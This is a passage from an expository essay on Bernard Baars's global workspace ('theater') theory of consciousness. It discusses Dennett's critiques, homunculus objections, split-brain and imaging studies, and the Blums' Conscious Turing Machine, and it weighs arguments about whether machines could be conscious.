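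Baars's best defense is to accept that the line between conscious and unconscious processing is blurred. A play has no exact starting millisecond, since the lights dim and the curtain rises before anyone speaks, but someone who arrives for the second act has still missed the beginning. Much of his evidence also concerns longer periods, such as the seconds in which a person rehearses a phone number or repeats what one voice says while ignoring another. Color phi doesn't undermine those contrasts. The theater metaphor would then survive the objection about timing, but Baars would have to drop the word "strictly".

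### Fame instead of a stage

In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) endorsed a version of the workspace model, the global neuronal workspace that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had developed from brain evidence. In their model, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it into a large-scale pattern of activity that makes it available to many processes. Dennett noted that Baars had described much the same consensus in 1988.

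Dennett compared consciousness to fame rather than to television, which had been one of Baars's main images in 1988. An event has to pass through a special medium to appear on television, but a person can become famous without going anywhere. Likewise, a content can become conscious where it is in the brain by gaining more influence than its rivals. Dennett called this "fame in the brain", though he thought "clout" was more accurate, because real fame requires other people to be conscious of the famous person.

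This is closer to Baars's proposals about the brain than it sounds, since his stage consists largely of the sensory areas, where a content can light up without moving anywhere else. The larger difference is that fame takes time. Dennett imagines a novelist, Jim, who is about to appear on a magazine cover and on Oprah Winfrey's show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up everyone's attention. Jim never becomes famous, even for an instant. Dennett thinks it makes equally little sense for a content to be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of the usual effects. On this view, being conscious consists in having those effects, so there is no finish line in time that a content crosses to become conscious.

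Dennett also insists that global access is consciousness, not a cause of it. Baars had said only that global access may be necessary for consciousness. Baars's theory therefore allows for scientists to discover a broadcast without consciousness, whereas Dennett would say that anyone who looks for an extra ingredient has misunderstood what they were trying to explain.

The philosopher Ned Block argues that experience can also occur without access. His best-known evidence is a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They usually felt that they had seen all twelve letters but could name only about four. When a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its letters, whichever row it was. Block concludes that people experience more letters than they can access. Dennett distinguishes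 fame from potential fame, and on his view the unreported letters could have become conscious but did not. Both interpretations fit the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether experience requires access. Baars's weaker claim leaves more unexplained than Dennett's, but it is easier to see what would count against it.

### From a stage to a shifting coalition

In 2013 Baars and colleagues stopped assigning the workspace to one anatomical place. They proposed a "functional hub" that can form anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, which they treat as one system. Signals compete until one coalition wins and broadcasts for about 100 to 200 milliseconds. The broadcast might come from the primary visual cortex for a star on a dark night, from the temporal lobe for a coffee cup within reach, and from the prefrontal cortex for a feeling of knowing. Only one broadcast can occur at a time, because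 simultaneous broadcasts would interfere with one another.

This version doesn't require a content to reach any particular region, so it has no finish line in space, but it does seem to have one in time, when the competition ends and the broadcast begins. It is unclear how sharp that transition is. In 2004 Claire Sergent and Dehaene studied the attentional blink, in which people often miss a word that comes soon after another target, and found that people mostly rated the word as either fully visible or not visible at all. In 2006 Morten Overgaard and colleagues, including Ramsoy, found more gradual ratings with a different task and scale.

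In 2013 Sergent and others showed people a faint striped patch and then used a cue to draw their attention to its location. The cue helped them see the patch even when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch had vanished. This suggests that whether something will become conscious can remain undecided for almost half a second. A defender of the Orwellian account could still say that people had been conscious of the patch all along and that the cue only saved their memory of it.

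In 2025, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the largest direct test of where conscious contents appear in the brain, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They compared Dehaene's theory with Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. Supporters of Tononi's theory expect to find this power mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories, along with researchers who favored neither, helped design the study and committed to predictions in advance.

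Ferrante and colleagues showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. The workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, with a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Supporters of Tononi's theory predicted that activity in the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did, and that areas there would stay synchronized throughout.

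The results did not fully support either side's predictions. The researchers could tell from frontal activity what category of picture a person was seeing, but not which way a face was turned, though this was plainly visible. Frontal and visual areas synchronized briefly, but the burst at the end was generally missing. Activity in the back of the cortex tracked how long the picture lasted, but the sustained synchrony did not appear. idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), a press release on the study, said the results challenged core assumptions of both theories.

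The results are slightly less of a problem for Baars's 2013 version than for Dehaene's, because Baars allows a broadcast of visual content to start at the back of the cortex. But the broadcast should still reach the frontal cortex, which is a large part of the audience. Perhaps frontal specialists received the direction of the face but did not respond to it because the task did not require it. In that case, researchers need another way to tell a broadcast from a signal that stayed in the visual areas. The missing burst at the end is also a problem if people consciously noticed the pictures disappear, though they may have paid little attention to this while looking for target pictures. The study also lacked a comparison that is important by Baars's own standard, between the brain's responses to conscious and unconscious pictures, because all the pictures were easy to see.

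## Whether the audience or the director is a homunculus

Dennett and Kinsbourne asked where and when a show in the brain could become conscious. An older objection concerns who watches it. Suppose someone explains the experience of seeing an apple by saying that an image of the apple appears on a screen in the brain, where an inner observer looks at it. Philosophers call such an observer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The homunculus must then see the apple, which requires another screen and another homunculus, and so on without end. Stopping the series early would not help, because the first homunculus already has the ability that the explanation was supposed to account for.

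In *Understanding Subjectivity*, Baars (1996) attributes the homunculus argument to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose attack on the "ghost in the machine" persuaded many scientists that the inner self was a delusion. A theater seems to invite the objection because it has spectators, and in Baars's theater both the audience and the director watch the stage.

### Spectators who experience nothing

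In the Cartesian theater, things become conscious by appearing before a conscious spectator. Baars's theater instead has many specialized, unconscious spectators, and only what is lit on stage is conscious. Since no spectator has an experience that would itself need explaining, there is no infinite regress. Baars adds that the audience members are merely metaphorical.

He gave this answer most directly in a 1997 *Neural Networks* paper with James Newman and Sung-Bae Cho, reprinted in a 2003 anthology. They wrote that the theory replaces the single homunculus with a large "audience of experts", who pay as much or as little attention as suits them. The blog post *Passing the Buck to Many Little Men* (2011) quotes the passage and objects that Baars has only exchanged one little man for a crowd, and now has to explain how each expert perceives and how their separate perceptions combine into one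 experience.

The theory can be defended against the objection that its experts are homunculi, although describing them as paying attention as they please invites it. In Hearsay, the speech program from which Baars took the workspace, a vocabulary module compared strings of sounds with a list of words. Its programmers could write out every step, and no step required the module to hear anything. The experts also don't have to combine their perceptions afterwards, because in Baars's theater these are combined on the way to the stage.

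A harder question is why sending a message to an audience that experiences nothing should produce an experience. Susan Greenfield came close to this question when she asked how an audience could be unconscious. Escaping the regress does not give Baars an answer, which is consistent with his cautious claim that global access is only a plausible necessary condition for consciousness.

### Dennett's test for a harmless homunculus

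In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett wrote that homunculi are a problem only if they have all the talents they were brought in to explain. He considered it progress if a theory could explain intelligent behavior as the work of a committee of ignorant, narrow-minded homunculi. In 2001 he again argued that homunculi can contain smaller homunculi as long as each is more stupid than the agent it helps to compose, because the series ends with members so simple that machines could replace them.

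Reading aloud shows how an ability can be explained by simpler and simpler processes. A person who reads a word aloud understands it, knows why they are reading and can stop. The routine that turns print into sound only matches letters to sounds. It depends on systems that recognize letters, and these depend on cells that respond to little more than an edge at a certain angle, so the explanation doesn't need a reader inside the cell.

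Dennett applied the test to his own comparison of consciousness to fame. The regress would return if parts of the brain had to be conscious of one another, as people are of a celebrity. He also pointed out that the computer scientist John McCarthy had described such an audience in 1959. McCarthy imagined the brain as a collection of demons and suggested that conscious thought might be what they shout for one another to hear.

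Most of Baars's audience passes the test, because a system that responds to frightened faces or stores the sound of a word is much less capable than a person. But Baars says that a conscious phrase also goes to systems that work out its "implications for thought and action", and for many sentences that would take most of what a person knows. Such a spectator would itself have to be made up of less capable systems, which Baars does not describe. Nothing prevents someone from describing them, so his account is incomplete but does not lead to a regress.

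### How the director decides

It is harder to say whether the director is a homunculus. Baars counts it among the unconscious contexts, but in his article on brain metaphors he compares it to a stage director "observing events on stage and ordering changes where needed". To do this, a director must understand the play well enough to improve it, which takes many of the abilities that a theory of the mind should explain.

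In his 1988 book, Baars divides part of the director's job among unconscious goal systems. He considers a child who has homework to do but wants to play outside. Thoughts of playing come up automatically, while thoughts of homework take effort, perhaps helped by an image of a pleased parent or a mocking older sibling. Each image recruits goal systems that in effect vote on what the child will pay attention to. The child may have to repeat the struggle after every break. On this account, the outcome depends on how much support each side attracts, and no one inside the child has to weigh the alternatives.

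Baars reintroduces a chooser elsewhere in the book when he proposes an "Options Context", which presents the things a person could make conscious next as a menu "from which one can choose the needed action". He doesn't explain who "one" is. The theory avoids a homunculus if another vote settles the choice, but not if someone has to read the menu. The voting account is better, and it resembles Dennett's 2001 description of the executive as a political coalition that temporarily controls the brain's competitions, rather than a place in the brain.

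### The observing self

Baars wants the self to observe as well as decide. He writes in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that an "observing self" seems to be a necessary framework for conscious experience. He quotes with admiration Dennett's 1978 remark that what I am conscious of is what *I* have access to, and says that Ryle, who doubted the observing self, "was wrong". Dennett's remark supports Baars less than it seems to, because in the same essay Dennett divides the work of this "I" among the boxes of a flow chart, including a control unit, a short-term memory and a unit that turns the memory's contents into speech.

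Baars's main evidence comes from split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, after which each half receives little of the other's visual information. In a well-known test from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the image of the snow. Gazzaniga called the system that invents such explanations the interpreter.

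Baars thinks this "narrative interpreter" behaves much as people expect a self to, since it takes in conscious information, comments on it and acts on it. In the article on brain metaphors, he adds that these patients often use the left hemisphere to talk to themselves, sometimes to make the right hemisphere obey. He suggests that the right hemisphere may have its own observer, which cannot speak but may deal with surprises through irony and jokes.

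The chicken experiment is good evidence for a narrator that knows fairly little. The narrator gave a fluent explanation without knowing why the left hand had moved, so it could easily be one of Dennett's narrow-minded committee members. But an entire hemisphere, with its own vision, language and memory, saw the claw and answered the question. If that hemisphere is the observer, it has nearly all the abilities of a person, and its own consciousness needs explaining. Baars doesn't separate the interpreter from the hemisphere that contains it.

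The idea of two observers is also less secure than it was in 1997. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients. The patients could report the presence and location of an object anywhere in their visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand, but they could not compare objects shown on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious agents, though other researchers think that remaining connections or subtle cues between the hemispheres could explain the results.

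None of this shows that Ryle was wrong. He argued against explaining experience by an observer who already has it, and a brain system that makes up reasons is not such an observer. Baars comes close to granting this in 1996, when he says that Ryle's argument applies only if nobody breaks the self down into parts that are better understood. This reply is sound, and it comes from Dennett, whom Baars quotes. Baars also argues that the notion of a self causes no noticeable trouble in daily life, but that doesn't show that the notion explains anything. His oddest argument is that the distorted maps of the body in the cortex, which anatomists call the sensorimotor homunculus, look like "a physical refutation of Ryle's position". Those maps are not observers of the kind Ryle argued against.

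Baars is more convincing when he suggests thinking of observers as pattern recognizers. His 1988 book gives a good example from the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. If you press gently on your eyeball, the world seems to jump, but when you move your eyes normally it stays still. The visual system must therefore distinguish the movements it produces from those that come from outside. A radar set can also distinguish self from world at this level, and one with a rotating dish needs to, or it might register the moon as a fast-moving object.

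### Whether consciousness needs a self

In 1988 Baars described the self as the deepest of a person's contexts, made up of goals and expectations that have been stable for so long the person no longer notices them. A self of this kind shapes experience without having to watch it. Baars distinguished it from the self-concept, what people believe about themselves. People notice the deeper self mainly when something violates it. He illustrated this with lines from T. S. Eliot about someone dressed for a party who reaches the bottom of the stairs, finds one more step than expected and comes down with a jolt.

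But Baars also thinks that a content may have to reach a self system to become conscious. This would give one member of the audience a special role, because a person would not be conscious of a broadcast that reached every specialist except the self system.

Part of Baars's evidence is that consciousness always seems to come with a sense of self. He notes that every English statement of personal experience has a personal pronoun, as in "I saw a pussycat". That shows little, since English sentences need a subject even when it refers to nothing, as in "It is raining".

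Baars also relies on rare disorders such as psychogenic fugue, which often follows severe stress. People in a fugue suddenly leave home, may take on a new identity, and later cannot remember what happened. Baars says it is as if consciousness had disappeared along with the usual self, sometimes for months. Yet someone who travels and answers to a new name can presumably report what they see at the time, so by Baars's own laboratory standard they are conscious, even though they forget it afterwards. Baars could reply that a different self had access during the fugue. But if a new self can always be found wherever there is consciousness, it is hard to see what would count against the claim that consciousness requires a self.

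A brain-scanning experiment from 2006 is evidence against Baars's suggestion that full consciousness may need self systems centered in the prefrontal cortex. Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach had people either sort pictures and sounds quickly or reflect on how these made them feel. A frontal region that was active during reflection became less active than at rest during the fast sorting, though people could see and hear what they were sorting. The researchers concluded that sensory awareness does not require this kind of self-related activity. Baars could answer that reflection uses the self-concept and that the deeper self was active throughout, but he would then need another way to detect the deeper self.

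Dennett warned that a theory with work left for "the Subject as Witness" has only postponed the problem. Such a theory is reassuring because it still seems to include someone who has the experiences, while a theory that describes only unconscious machinery will strike many people as no longer being about consciousness. Dennett quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and "by God, it had better be me". Dennett answers that the subject is already present in all the effects a conscious content has on memory, speech and action, so a theory that accounts for these effects leaves no further work for a subject to do.

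By this standard, most of Baars's self system is a set of mechanisms. It keeps goals stable across situations, distinguishes the body's movements from movements in the world, and produces a commentary. None of these jobs requires the system to have experiences. The self-access condition is the exception, because it gives the system a role in making things conscious without specifying which of its jobs matters. Baars never says that the self system is conscious, so he avoids the regress. But he has not explained why information reaching the self system should make a difference to consciousness when information reaching the grammar system does not.

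In *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, Shanahan provisionally endorses the central claims of global workspace theory but argues that the theory does not by itself give a complete objective account of the conscious subject.

### A theater with no director

One way to find out whether the theater needs an inner observer is to describe it exactly enough that any such observer would have to appear in the description. The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum have tried this with the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model based on Baars's theater that they set out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The name refers to Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. The Blums wanted an equally simple model of consciousness, and they do not present their machine as a model of the brain.

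The stage holds exactly one item at a time. The audience consists of perhaps ten million or more processors, each running its own program. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a short message with a number indicating its importance. The messages meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and a weighted coin toss decides each match. The winner of the tournament goes on stage, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors at once.

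Suppose four processors submit messages with importance 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the first two messages compete, the one with importance 2 wins with a probability of 2/3. The winner enters the final with their combined importance of 3, and the winner of the other match enters with 7. The message with importance 4 therefore has a 4/7 chance of winning its first match and a 7/10 chance of winning the final, or 4/10 overall. The others have chances of 1/10, 2/10 and 3/10. Each message's chance equals its share of the total importance, however the messages are paired. No part of the machine compares all the messages or understands any of them.

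The Blums left out the central executive because the processors can do its work together. In their example, someone at a party cannot remember another guest's name. One processor submits the question, and if the question wins, all the processors receive it. Another may supply where the two people met, and that clue, once broadcast, may enable a third to find the name. No part of the system has to know in advance which processor can help. Processors that prove useful to each other can form direct links and stop using the stage, much as a practiced skill drops out of consciousness in Baars's theory. A learning procedure also adjusts the importance that processors assign to their messages, so a processor that has rated its messages too highly becomes less likely to do so again.

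This shows that selection and broadcast can work with no one watching or choosing, which answers the charge that a theater must have a homunculus. It shows less about intelligence, because the processors that compete in the simple tournament can run very complicated programs, most of which the model does not specify. A designer could put nearly all of a person's abilities into one processor, so that the stage contributed little. Dennett's test would then apply to that processor.

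Whether such a machine would be conscious is a separate question. In the 2022 paper, the Blums define conscious awareness in the machine as all the processors receiving the broadcast, but a definition cannot show that the machine feels anything. They explain the feeling of consciousness mainly by a processor that builds a model of the world. This model includes the machine itself, labeled as conscious, and uses a rich inner language of sights, sounds and other sensations. In *AI Consciousness Is Inevitable*, first posted in 2024, they argue that their design broadly agrees with many of the main theories of consciousness and that engineers could build it, and they conclude that conscious machines are inevitable.

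The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the underlying assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, particularly on how a living body constantly regulates and maintains itself. A computer simulation of a storm does not make anything wet, and a simulation of a conscious brain might likewise lack consciousness. Neither Seth nor the Blums have shown whether life is necessary. A machine that labels itself conscious would report being conscious whether or not it felt anything. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about feeling once the machine has all the abilities and reactions of a conscious person.

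Baars addressed a related argument in 1997 from some philosophers, who said that because computers could run a theater model without being conscious, the model could not be describing consciousness. He replied that brains do many things differently from computers, and that few scientists would rely on computers in place of direct evidence from the brain. By the same reasoning, the Blums' machine can show that a theater runs without a director, but evidence that its broadcast comes with experience would have to come from elsewhere.
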